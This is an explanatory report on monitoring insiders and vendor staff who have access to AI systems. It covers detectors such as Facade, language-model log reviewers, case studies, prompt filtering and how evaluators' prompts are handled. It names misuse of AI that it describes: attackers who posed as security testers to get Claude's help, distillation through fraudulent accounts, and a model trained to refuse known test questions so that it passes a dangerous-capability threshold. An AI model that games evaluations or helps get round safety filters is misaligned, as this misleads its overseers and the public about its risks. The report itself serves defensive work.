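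Two decades after Axelsson's paper, Erbacher still found that most published systems had false positive rates of around 1 in 100. He calculated that a company receiving 2.5 terabytes of network traffic a day would need over 36,000 analysts on every shift to check the false alerts from one such system. In practice the number would be lower, because the calculation assumes that the system judges every packet of data separately and that nobody groups the alerts. But it shows that even a low false positive rate produces many false alerts when a system makes a large number of judgements.

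A detector can do very well in tests and still overwhelm its users with false positives. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector for malicious commands on Windows computers. It averaged 99.8% precision and 99% recall on test data. In one trial it caught all 83 malicious commands, some of which came from its training data, while Windows Defender caught eight. On a live stream of commands from many machines, it produced far more false positives than expected, which Stamp attributed to the base rate of malicious commands.

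Stamp had balanced the data with artificial malicious examples, a common practice that helps a program learn but makes misuse look much more frequent than it is. The detector in the worked example, with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would have a precision of 98.8% if half of all cases were misuse, but only 0.08% if one case in 100,000 were.

The unit also matters, because a low false-alarm rate per event can add up to a much higher rate per day. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless prompts, and each tester sends 300 prompts a day. If the errors are independent, it will flag about 3% of each tester's harmless days, which is worse than the rate in the top row of the table. Anyone comparing two monitoring products should first check whether each rate is per prompt, per day or per some other unit.

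Precision rises with the base rate, so a developer can also improve it, without lowering the false positive rate, by closely watching the people whose access is most tempting to misuse. Suppose misuse occurs on one worker-day in 1,000 among the eight testers whose model has its biology filters off. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would then have a precision of 7.4%, the same as a detector with a false positive rate a hundred times lower applied to everyone. Eight people working for 30 days would produce only two or three false alerts, few enough for someone to examine each one properly.

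Nobody knows the real base rate of misuse among vendors' staff, so the five days in 500,000 are an assumption. A developer whose monitoring has found no misuse can't tell whether there was none or the monitoring missed it.

### How Google's Facade scores an event

Google has used Facade since 2018 as a last line of defence against misuse by insiders. It covers three activities: opening documents, querying data tables, and sending requests to internal websites and services. For each event, it calculates how surprising it is for that sort of person to use that particular resource.

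Facade divides the event into a context and an action. The context describes the person, including their broad type of job, how long they have worked at Google and, above all, whom they work with. Facade works out who these colleagues are from shared meetings, code reviews (in which one programmer checks another's work), shared managers and shared cost centres (the budgets that pay for staff).

Facade describes each action only by who has previously used the item involved. For example, it represents a planning document for a new phone as a list of the people who have opened it, weighted by how often they did so. It ignores the document's text and doesn't distinguish between viewing the document and sharing it.

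Neural networks convert the context and the action into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that work like positions on a map. Training places people near the things that people like them tend to use. The score is the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which depends on the angle between them. Facade scales every embedding to length 1, so the formula is short:

cosine distance = 1 − (context · action)

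The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose an engineer's context is (0.8, 0.6). A document at (0.6, 0.8) has a distance of 1 − (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.04, so opening it is ordinary for this engineer. A document at (0, 1) has a distance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so opening it is more suspicious. Real embeddings are much longer than two numbers, but the calculation is the same.

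The networks need examples of both normal and suspicious events to learn the difference, but Google has very few examples of real misuse, so the training program makes artificial ones. If the log shows that Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a chip design, the program keeps both events as normal examples. It then swaps the files to create mismatched pairs, Alice with the chip design and Bob with the budget. It makes ten mismatched pairs for every real event and trains the networks to give real events low scores and mismatched pairs high ones.

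Some of these labels are wrong. If Alice and Bob do the same job, the mismatched pairs are perfectly normal, and some of the real events in the log may be misuse that nobody noticed. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that mislabelled mismatches don't matter in the ideal case, where the networks can fit unlimited data perfectly. In that case, training makes the scores rank events by a ratio called lift:

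lift = P(action, context) / (P(action) × P(context))

Lift divides how often this type of person and this item appear together in the log by how often they would if people opened items at random. A lift well above 1 means they appear together much more often than they would by chance, and a lift close to 0 means they almost never do.

Suppose a log of a million events contains 500 openings of a chip design. Chip engineers generate 2% of all events, so by chance they would make ten of the 500 openings. They make 450, a lift of 45. Sales staff generate 20% of all events, so by chance they would make 100 of the openings. They make two, a lift of 0.02, and Facade would give those two openings a high score.

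Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps the system from flagging things just because they are rare. For example, an archivist who opens an obscure file gets a low score if it is the sort of file archivists open, even though both the job and the file are unusual.

With billions of events, even rare errors by the networks can fill the top of the ranking, so Facade filters out common events. It removes a high-scoring event if enough other people with similar colleagues have used similar resources. For example, if six accountants suddenly open files about a factory, they have probably started a new project. The filter relies on the assumption that corrupting several people is much harder than corrupting one, as does two-party authorisation. It would therefore tend to hide misuse by a team acting together.

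Finally, Facade combines each person's events from the past seven days, because misuse often consists of several slightly odd actions rather than a single glaring one. It groups similar actions into clusters, takes the highest score in each cluster and adds those together. Adding up all the scores would put the busiest people at the top, since loading one web page can set off many further requests.

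Suppose one person opens 50 files from a single unfamiliar project, each scoring 0.9, and another opens one file from each of five unrelated projects, each scoring 0.7. Adding up all the scores would give the first person 45 and the second 3.5. Facade's method gives the first 0.9 and the second 3.5, so the second person ranks higher. The same method makes Facade poor at detecting bulk copying, which a volume threshold catches easily.

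### Fifteen volunteers

To test Facade, Google had 15 employees act as dishonest insiders for two weeks under supervision. They sought four kinds of material: a media-sharing platform's finances and ranking methods, plans for a hardware product, unpublished AI research including model weights, and undisclosed security flaws. The organisers set the goals but did not say what to open. The volunteers used the access they already had, took nothing out of the company and reported what they had done. Investigators used these reports to identify 980 attack events in a log that grows by about 10 billion events a year.

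When events were scored one at a time, the highest-ranked attack event had a false positive rate below 0.0003%, but this figure applies only to that event. Google's log grows by about 27 million events a day, so reviewers working down the ranking might have to check about 80 events a day to reach it. If they checked one event in 100,000, about 270 a day, they would find four of the 980 attack events, all aimed at the hardware product. At one in 10,000, about 2,700 a day, they would find nearly a tenth of the events aimed at the hardware product and at least one event for three of the four targets. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this too expensive to do continuously.

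Ranking people worked much better. If reviewers had examined the ten people Facade ranked highest each day, skipping anyone they had examined in the previous week, they would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers. Ten people a day is less than 0.01% of the company's workforce of more than 100,000. Simpler ways of combining the scores, such as adding or averaging them, needed far more reviews to do as well.

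Ten random reviews a day for two weeks would have had about a 2% chance of reaching even one of the 15 volunteers. Facade, which was trained without any examples of attacks, did more than a hundred times better but still missed 11 or 12 of the volunteers. With so few volunteers, the true share it would catch could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to a half.

The trial favoured Facade because the organisers asked the volunteers to look for information outside their normal area of work, which is what the system measures. The calculation also favours it by assuming that a reviewer recognises an attacker every time, though a real employee might have a convincing excuse. Many of the 980 events were harder to detect because they were innocuous in themselves, such as looking up a colleague in the company directory. However, a reviewer needs only one good alert to start an investigation that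 can uncover the rest.

Facade's low recall and low false positive rate both result from a very strict cut-off. Facade ranks events, and someone has to decide how far down the ranking reviewers should go. Harmful and harmless events are mixed throughout, because honest employees sometimes open odd documents and thieves do plenty of ordinary things. A stricter cut-off therefore removes many harmless events from review but also some harmful ones. Google chose a very strict one because it has so many events to score. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a large company with 10 million events a day, where even a 0.1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 alerts daily, and analysts would soon ignore them.

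If the trial's figures replace the assumed ones in the worked example, a false positive rate of 0.01% still gives 50 false alerts in 500,000 worker-days. But with a recall of 20% to 27%, the detector finds about one of the five days of misuse instead of four, and precision falls from 7.4% to between 2% and 3%. The comparison is rough because the trial counted attackers over two weeks, while the example counts days of misuse.

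Facade performed well with outdated training data and fairly well with contaminated training data. A model whose training data ended a year before the trial did about as well at the very top of the ranking as one trained on recent data, even though Google had reorganised many teams in the meantime. The researchers also added copies of the attack events to the training data and labelled them as normal, to simulate attackers who had gone unnoticed for months. With up to four copies of each event, Facade still ranked some of the attacks in the top 1 in 100,000, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance.

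Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade uncovered several serious events that nobody had suspected within weeks of its introduction, though they don't say how many. The researchers all worked at Google when they built the system, and outsiders can't repeat the trial because its data is confidential. They have published the model's code, so another company could run its own trial. They say the system's main limitation is that it can't flag people who steal the files their own work requires them to read.

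### Would it work on a vendor's staff?

Facade scores the vendors and contractors who work in Google's systems, but every volunteer in the trial was a full-time employee, and the paper gives no separate results for outside staff. How well Facade detects misuse by outside staff therefore has to be inferred from how the system works.

The main problem is likely to be a lack of context about outside testers. A tester may attend no meetings in the developer's calendar and review none of its code. The tester's manager is in the vendor's personnel system, and a single cost centre may cover the whole contract. Without these features, Facade would have little basis for distinguishing one of the 40 hypothetical testers from another, though it could probably still identify a hardware plan as something an outside tester has no obvious reason to open.

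The action is also a problem, at least for testers, because all 40 send requests to the same endpoint every day, so each request has a high lift. Facade doesn't use the content of requests, so a prompt about the project and one sent for a friend would get the same score. It might flag a tester who reached another model's endpoint, but a well-designed scope would already have blocked that. Even without that block, Facade discards the first recorded use of any resource because there is no history to compare it with, so it would miss the first recorded request to a new model.

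The method would not work at all with shared keys. Kantchelian et al. say that Facade doesn't apply to accounts that belong to programs, because programs have no coworkers. An API key shared by five people doesn't belong to an identifiable person either.

The approach looks more promising for support and hosting staff. An engineer who answers customers' complaints opens many different accounts and files, so a system can learn a normal pattern and look for deviations. The vendor could also supply substitutes for the missing features, such as shift rosters, team lists and each person's assigned support tickets. The system could then check whether an engineer opened the account of a customer whose ticket was assigned to someone on another team. This would need the vendor's cooperation and accurate data, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

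### Language models as reviewers

A language model could fill part of this gap, because it can read the content that Facade ignores. Evidence on how well such models review logs comes mostly from simulations. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on finding insider misuse in the logs of an invented company. The logs cover 51 days and contain 2,904 records, of which 106 relate to misuse by three employees.

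The models first examined a period before anyone had misbehaved, which showed how often they would flag innocent people. They then read the logs a week at a time and picked out employees who showed at least two warning signs. Finally, they studied each of those employees in detail and gave a verdict.

The main ranking of the models covers only two of the three culprits. The third had carelessly left a password in some code. That counts as one warning sign, so the two-sign rule would always miss it, and Flynt gave the case to a separate scanner. The rule would also miss a vendor's engineer who pastes a key into a public website once and does nothing else wrong, so a developer needs some rules that act on a single event.

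Flynt scored the verdicts with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Eight of the ten models found both culprits and wrongly accused one innocent person, giving each a recall of 1, a precision of two-thirds and an F1 of 0.80. The F1 does not reflect how many innocent people a model flagged before the final stage. In the period before any misuse, DeepSeek v3.2 flagged one of 48 innocent employees (a false positive rate of 0.021), while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 (0.813). Both had an F1 of 0.80 because the final stage cleared nearly everyone Llama had flagged. In a real company, clearing them would have meant investigating four-fifths of the innocent staff in detail.

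Even the better rate, 0.021, would be too high for a large workforce. Among 2,000 vendor staff, it would flag about 42 innocent people over a comparable period.

The innocent person whom all eight models accused was Chris, an employee whose login had been stolen. One of the culprits had tricked him over the phone, and 17 minutes after the call somebody logged in to his account from an unfamiliar computer. The eight models connected the call with the login but still treated Chris as a suspect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him because the intruder's computer and login method didn't match the ones he normally used. Opus also noted that he had been working as usual that day. A developer that made the same mistake would treat an honest contractor as a thief while the real thief still had access.

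When Flynt replaced the structured instructions with ordinary prose, two smaller Claude models no longer identified the phone trick, although their F1 scores stayed the same.

These results are a weak guide to real performance. With only two culprits in the ranking, a single wrong accusation lowers F1 from 1.0 to 0.80. Misuse was also far more common than in the worked example, with three culprits in a company of about 50 people. Some log records contained hints that real logs would lack. For instance, when a culprit moved an archive of stolen files, the record included the day the copying had begun. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better, but a test with two culprits could not show by how much.

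### The trouble with borrowed test data

Flynt built a new simulation partly out of dissatisfaction with the CERT dataset, the standard test for this kind of research. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute first released the dataset in 2013. It contains invented logs of logins, emails, web browsing, file use and removable drives at a large organisation, including a few scripted cases of misuse. *ADSAGE* (Garchery and Granitzer, 2020) reports that version 6.2 has one example of each of five scenarios. In one, an employee starts logging in after hours and uploads data to WikiLeaks. In another, a disgruntled administrator steals his supervisor's password and sends an alarming email to the whole organisation in the supervisor's name.

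Misuse is suitably rare in the dataset, at about one worker-day in 100,000. But the dataset's creators generated the harmless activity by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that this makes it much more predictable than the behaviour of real staff. A detector tested on the dataset will therefore raise fewer false alerts than it would in a real company. Flynt adds that the way the data was made allows records to contradict one another, and that the dataset contains no logs from login services or attacks that begin with a phone call.

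Flynt also cites a comparison that supports these complaints. Existing detection methods averaged an F1 of 0.99 on the CERT dataset, but only 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulation. Garchery and Granitzer mention an earlier system that did worse on CERT, catching 86% of the threats with a false positive rate of 20%, which would mean 200,000 false alarms for every million samples.

Their own experiment shows the risk of relying on invented data. They compared a neural network with a simple rule that flags any login to a computer the person hasn't used before. When reviewers examined up to a tenth of all users each day, the network caught an average of 81% of the misuse in the invented CERT logins and the rule caught 62%, though the network's results varied widely between runs. They then used real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where security testers had staged attacks.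 The network and a similar rule both caught about 25% of the misuse when reviewers examined up to about a twelfth of the users.

A developer that monitors vendors has good reason to begin with rules like this one, which cost almost nothing and are easy to explain to the person they flag. To find out how well its monitoring works, it will need figures from its own systems. Reviewers can easily count false alerts over a few ordinary weeks. Recall is harder to measure, because reviewers can't count the misuse they miss. The developer would have to do what Google did and arrange for a few trusted people, in this case at the vendor, to misuse their access in agreed ways without telling the reviewers.

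## Misuse that looks like authorised work

A trial with volunteers can measure recall only for the kinds of misuse the volunteers act out. Some misuse would escape any monitoring system because it produces the same records as honest work.

Monitoring separates misuse from work only where the two differ in something that a system records. A detector receives records and nothing else, so if an honest tester and a dishonest one generate identical records, it has to treat them identically. A simple ratio shows how much an alert is worth:

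alert strength = recall / false positive rate

If misuse and honest work generate every kind of record equally often, any detector will flag both at the same rate, a ratio of 1, and reviewing its alerts is no better than reviewing people at random. Suppose one session in 100,000 is misuse and the only difference is timing, with 40% of misuse sessions and 10% of honest ones falling outside the tester's shift. Flagging the off-shift sessions gives a ratio of 4, which raises the chance that a flagged session is misuse to about 4 in 100,000. No detector that uses only whether a session was on or off shift can do better. If a second, unrelated difference had a ratio of 25, the ratio for sessions showing both would be 100, and about one in 1,000 of those sessions would be misuse.

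A developer can therefore improve its monitoring by recording a new kind of data, provided that the data differs between misuse and authorised work. But the difference is useless until somebody looks for it, as happened at Google.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer on the systems that run its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to read confidential material about the chips, machines and software involved. The indictment alleges that between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account.

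When Ding opened those files, he probably looked like any other engineer in his job. Google was already using Facade, but its builders acknowledge that it can't flag people who steal files they need for their own work. The uploads differed from normal work because they sent the material to an account Google didn't control. Google logged transfers to outside storage services and monitored certain transfers out of its network. Google still took 19 months to discover the first uploads, partly because, according to the indictment, how he copied the material helped him evade immediate detection.

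In December 2023 Google detected a new upload to a different personal account while Ding was in China. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted evidence of the work he had done, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. An honest but careless employee might have given the same explanation. On about 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Google then searched his network history and found the year of earlier uploads.

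The alert led Google to Ding, but Google uncovered most of the theft through a search prompted by the news from Beijing, which did not come from its telemetry. The three-week gap mattered because, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would be after the interview. The files were already in his personal account by then, so Google's logs would probably not have shown the download.

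Google's records of where he was working were also wrong. Its badge system recorded him at his US office on three days in December when he was in China, because another employee had scanned his badge. Camera footage from the entrance showed who had come in, but Google didn't review it until about 29 December. Google also had an automated check that compared badge scan and login locations. The indictment's account of the discovery doesn't mention whether that check produced an alert.

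At trial, the defence argued that many of the documents were available to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports. Prosecutors maintained that Google had restricted the trade secrets to people whose duties involved them. The dispute also matters for monitoring, because it is harder to spot a suspicious opening of a document that many people routinely open.

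In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge later threw out the espionage counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's finding that the evidence did not show Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government during the period of the thefts. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Ding was sentenced to 12 months minus one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

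### Coinbase's support contractors

In a filing to the US securities regulator on 15 May 2025, the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (2025) reported that somebody had apparently paid multiple contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to collect customers' information. The workers took it from systems they needed for their jobs. Over the previous months, Coinbase's monitoring had detected them opening data "without business need", and the company had dismissed them. It concluded that these cases formed a single campaign only after it received an extortion email on 11 May.

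Business need is one difference that a company can choose to record. An honest agent usually has a request from the customer whose account they open. Coinbase doesn't explain how it judged need, but the obvious way is to compare the accounts agents opened with customers' support requests. That would not expose an agent who sold the details of customers they had helped.

Recognising the campaign required different evidence, showing what the dismissed workers had in common. They might have worked at the same site, or the same fraudsters might have contacted the customers whose accounts the workers had viewed. Coinbase could have collected some of this evidence itself, but not records of payments to the workers or their private messages.

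A lawsuit against TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that supplied some of the agents, alleges that one worker in India photographed as many as 200 customer accounts in a day for $200 per picture, and that her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). At one picture per customer, the buyers would have owed her $2 million, so these figures call for some caution. Photographing a screen leaves no record on the computer, but opening 200 extra accounts does, and even a simple volume threshold should have flagged it.

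The lawsuit dates the thefts from September 2024, while Coinbase had put the breach in late December. It also claims that team leaders and operations managers took part. If so, reviews by the vendor's own supervisors would have been useless, and comparisons with colleagues would have been unreliable. TaskUs calls the allegations entirely without merit and says it found only two employees who stole data. It also said the criminals had targeted other firms serving the same client, according to a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. Fortune (2025) reported that TaskUs laid off 226 people working for Coinbase in January 2025. The lawsuit claims the firm did this because it couldn't identify everyone involved, but the layoffs alone don't prove that.

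The agents' limited access prevented worse losses. They could not move customers' funds or see passwords, and Coinbase says the stolen data included only the last four digits of Social Security numbers. But the stolen names, addresses, identity documents and account balances were enough for criminals to impersonate Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over money. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers. In 2025 Coinbase paid $311.2 million in reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to the annual report reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026).

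### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 a team that searches OpenAI's offices for surveillance equipment found a hidden audio recorder in a conference room, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). In October the US Department of Justice announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has not been convicted, and the account of his conduct comes from prosecutors and OpenAI.

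Conversations in a room don't generate access records, so those records can't show that somebody listened in. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Even perfect monitoring of the systems holding that material could have missed the recorder.

Investigators did find other records that they now consider relevant. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings*, the engineer had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of company leaders. Someone arranging a meeting might ask most of the same questions. Cameras had also recorded him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*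 reports that the room had no camera when the recorder was installed. OpenAI added one after finding the device, and the FBI says the new camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television where the recorder had been.

Each of these records is weak evidence without the recorder. Plenty of employees walk past rooms they have no permission to enter, and an alert for each would overwhelm the security team. The sweep worked because it searched for the device, so nobody had to suspect a particular person first.

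Prosecutors also cite a chatbot account associated with the engineer's wife, which had been used to ask for help with a recording device. They say the account shared several identifiers with his own. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that a judge ordered him to stay in custody until at least 6 November.

Vendor staff can create the same kind of risk when they work on a developer's premises. Escorts, staff screening and supervised rooms for reading documents do not depend on logs, and Charnock and colleagues list them among the measures that other industries use for outside assessors.

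### Monitoring what people ask a model

Unlike a door or a file server, a model endpoint gives monitoring the text of what each person asked for. Developers typically use an input filter, which checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter, which often checks the answer while the model is still writing it. Each filter estimates how likely the text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as help with malware. The developer might block anything with a score above 0.9, record a flag for scores between 0.5 and 0.9, and let everything else through.

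The output filter helps when someone words a harmful request innocently, because the harmful part still has to appear in the answer. However, both filters will give the same score to a toxicologist and a poisoner who ask the same question about a drug.

A developer can also look at usage patterns over the account's history, such as the timing and subjects of prompts, how many the filters flagged, and how often the person reworded a request after a refusal. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000. If the errors are independent, an honest customer who sends 300 prompts has about a 26% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 16 in a million chance of five or more. Waiting for five flags would then remove nearly all false alerts about ordinary customers. But errors are often not independent, and a nurse who asks about overdoses all week could easily collect five.

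Linking accounts can reveal misuse that is spread too thinly to show up in any one of them. The monitoring program groups accounts that share enough attributes, such as a payment card, a device, a network address, nearly identical prompts or activity that starts and stops at the same times.

It is difficult to choose how much two accounts must have in common before they are treated as one person's, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a certain attribute, about 500,000 pairs will share it by coincidence. Requiring two such independent attributes would reduce the expected number to 0.5, but in reality attributes often go together. A married couple may share a card, a home network and a computer, which makes their accounts look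 like one person's even if neither knows what the other is asking.

Vendors cause the same confusion on a larger scale. The 40 hypothetical testers have identical laptops, work the same shifts and send similar prompts about the same dangerous subjects, so a program that detects coordinated misuse would probably rank them as most suspicious. The developer can avoid this by giving the program a list of approved testers and having it ignore links between them. Links to accounts outside the list deserve more attention. If a tester's project laptop is also used to log in to an unknown customer's account, the tester may be sharing access with someone else, or may have a personal subscription.

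### What developers say they have caught

Linking accounts is particularly important for detecting distillation, the training of one model on another model's answers. Companies can do this with permission, but leading developers forbid competitors from doing it with their models. A distiller needs a huge number of answers. Most of the questions can be harmless, such as requests to explain a piece of code, so content filters have little to detect.

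In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is below 700 exchanges per account, which one of the hypothetical testers would reach on their third day of work. Many of the accounts may have been far busier, but with an average this low, a limit on each account would not be enough. Anthropic said it identified the campaigns partly from network addresses and request metadata.

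Google reported in February 2026 that it had detected more than 100,000 prompts in a campaign to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. That count covers a wider range of misuse, including scams and covert political influence.

All these figures come from the companies' own records, and no outside body appears to have audited them. The companies have reasons to publicise what they catch. A large number makes their security look effective, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The figures may still be accurate. Making detailed accusations against named competitors carries some risk for the accuser, which is a mild reason to believe the accusations.

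More seriously, the figures can't be used to calculate recall or precision. Anthropic's 24,000 accounts are only the ones it found, and nobody can say what share of the total they were. The companies' totals also don't show how many honest customers they investigated or wrongly banned. A developer could let an outside auditor examine a random sample of its decisions, including accounts it had cleared, without publishing anyone's prompts. This would help measure the developer's mistakes, but it would still miss any misuse that the auditor couldn't recognise either.

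### The red-teamer and the curious user

Content filters work worst on the people most likely to have a legitimate reason to use a dangerous model. Suppose they flag 60% of the 40 testers' prompts, because the testers' job is to seek out forbidden answers. At 12,000 prompts a day, that is 7,200 flags. If a tester who is secretly helping a friend attack a company also has 60% of their prompts flagged, the alert strength (the ratio of the two flag rates) is 1, and the flags don't help identify that tester.

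It would be better for the developer to turn off the filters' blocking for the testers and keep the scoring than to exempt the testers from the filters altogether. The testers could then do their work, and investigators would still have a record of what the filters flagged. The scores will help an investigator who already has a name or a date, but they will not be enough to identify who is dishonest.

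Finding a dishonest tester requires a record of what each person was supposed to be doing. Testers could enter a short plan before each session, such as "try to get instructions for attacking home routers", and a language model could compare it with the prompts that follow. Suppose the 40 testers each hold four sessions a day, and 5% of honest sessions stray from the plan. A reviewer would have eight innocent sessions to check each day instead of 7,200 flagged prompts. Reviewers could also compare sessions with the filed reports, because a tester who finds a serious weakness should normally report it. They can then question anyone who gets a dangerous answer and files nothing, or who keeps adapting the answer to a real organisation.

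Plans have drawbacks. Good red-teamers follow up surprising answers, so the most inventive ones will depart from their plans most often, and penalising this would make the testing worse. A plan, like a purpose field in an access rule, also records only what the tester claims. Even a tester who follows an honest plan may get a dangerous answer and use it months later.

Outsiders sometimes pretend to be red-teamers. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. They had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were carrying out defensive tests. A filter that reads only the conversation might not distinguish this story from a real tester's explanation. A real tester working for the developer also has a named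 account and a current access grant, which can be checked without judging the story.

A curious user may get into a model they have no right to use and ask it only for recipes, essays and holiday plans. Content filters correctly find nothing harmful in these prompts, and the group that reportedly used Mythos Preview is said to have kept to harmless tasks for this reason. The misuse is that the person isn't authorised to use the model, so the developer should compare each request with the access grants on record. A single request that no grant covers is enough to justify an alert, whatever the prompt contains.

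This comparison fails when the curious user borrows an authorised tester's session. The account, model and grant all match, and the prompts are harmless. A new device or an unlikely location might still reveal the borrower, but perhaps nothing will if the borrower uses the tester's own laptop during the tester's shift.

Unauthorised use matters even when the request hurts nobody, such as one for a holiday plan. Someone can use the same connection to get a dangerous question answered the next day, and distillers collect harmless answers to train other models. An unreleased model is also confidential, and anyone who uses it learns something about what it can do. Harmless use should therefore lead to a quick end to the access, but not to the same punishment as an attack.

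### Who should read an evaluator's prompts

Every method that compares prompts with assigned work requires somebody to read the prompts. When the person under review is an independent evaluator, the developer sees the test its own model is supposed to pass.

The developer has good reasons to want access to the evaluator's prompts. It may have given the evaluator a version with the safeguards off, and it will have to answer for any harm. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can fine-tune models and study the safety filters learn how to bypass those filters, and that this knowledge could help an attacker if it leaked. An evaluator who works for several AI companies might also unintentionally pass one company's secrets to another. Without a record of the prompts, the developer would have trouble investigating any of these problems.

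Evaluators worry that a developer that knows the test questions can prepare for them. Suppose a test of dangerous abilities has 500 questions, and the model can answer 40% of them. The developer has seen 100 of them and trains the model to refuse those. The model still answers 40% of the other 400, so it scores 160 out of 500, or 32%. If the evaluator's danger threshold is 35%, the model passes even though its abilities haven't changed. This can also happen by accident, because logged prompts can end up in training data.

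The loss extends beyond one test, because good questions are expensive to write and evaluators often want to reuse them on later models and on competitors' models. Questions about weapons may also be secret themselves. Outsiders trust an external evaluation largely because the developer doesn't control it, so a developer that reads the prompts will find it harder to convince outsiders, even if it behaves perfectly.

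Several arrangements give the developer part of what it wants:

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate security team | Everything, but only a few staff who don't train models | The evaluator has to trust the developer's internal rules |
| Activity records only | Account, device, time, model and length of prompt | Misuse that shows only in the text goes unnoticed |
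| Automated review in a sealed system | An alert when prompts don't fit the agreed task | The developer can't easily check the reviewer's mistakes |
| Archive that needs both parties' keys | Nothing until both agree to open it | An evaluator under suspicion can delay the investigation |
| Independent monitor | The monitor's conclusions | Someone has to pay for the monitor and give it access |

A sealed system could use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading the data inside. Charnock and colleagues discuss enclaves mainly as a way to give evaluators deeper access without exposing the developer's secrets, but enclaves could also protect evaluators' data from the developer. They caution that such tools probably need to be more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale. For example, enclaves still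 require all parties to be online at once.

An evaluator can also keep its most valuable questions for a single run at the end and never use them again. The developer may then read them without affecting that result. This needs no new technology, but the evaluator has to write a fresh set for every model and can't compare models on the same questions.

In red-teaming, the developer loses less than it might seem by not reading the prompts, because most of the text would set off its filters whether or not the tester was honest. Records of an unknown device, an off-duty session or a request to a model outside the grant distinguish honest testers from dishonest ones better, and they reveal little about the test. They would not catch a tester who used an approved laptop during working hours to work on the wrong target. The evaluator's own manager is the natural person to look for that, since the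 manager already knows the test, but the allegations about supervisors at TaskUs are a reason not to rely on the manager alone. An independent monitor could read a random 5% of sessions, which would be eight a day for the 40 testers, and tell the developer only about those unrelated to the assigned work.

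## Acting on alerts, and whether the controls are enough

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and in vendor work the developer and the vendor share the power to act. Only the vendor can discipline or dismiss the person who used an account, but the account keeps working until the developer closes it.

### From an alert to a dead key

Suppose that late on a Thursday, a program comparing prompts with session plans flags tester 23, one of the hypothetical vendor's 40 testers. The tester planned to look for instructions on attacking home routers, but nine of the last 30 prompts concern the login page of a named hospital. The tester sent them at 21:00, three hours after the shift ended.

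An analyst at the developer first triages the alert, deciding quickly whether it deserves an investigation and how urgent it is. This takes perhaps 15 minutes, because the developer's own records show the model version, the grant the request relied on and any approved exception. The analyst then needs to find out whether the tester was meant to be working late and whether anybody assigned the hospital work, which only the vendor knows.

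The tester's manager could answer both questions but might also warn the tester or be involved, as the Coinbase lawsuit alleges some team leaders were. It is safer for the contract to name a security contact at the vendor who doesn't run the project and can be reached at night.

While waiting for an answer, the analyst has to decide whether to leave the account active. Suspending it pauses access and takes a minute to undo. Revoking it ends access permanently, including open sessions and keys already issued. The analyst should be able to suspend a single account without approval, because if the suspension is a mistake, one tester loses an evening's work. Suspending all 40 accounts would stop the project, so somebody more senior should make that decision.

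Developers may not have settled who holds these powers. Carlucci and colleagues found that the companies' public documents name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can narrow, restrict or pause it. The companies may have assigned these powers without saying so publicly. A vendor contract has a similar gap if it states who approves new accounts but not who can disable one outside working hours.

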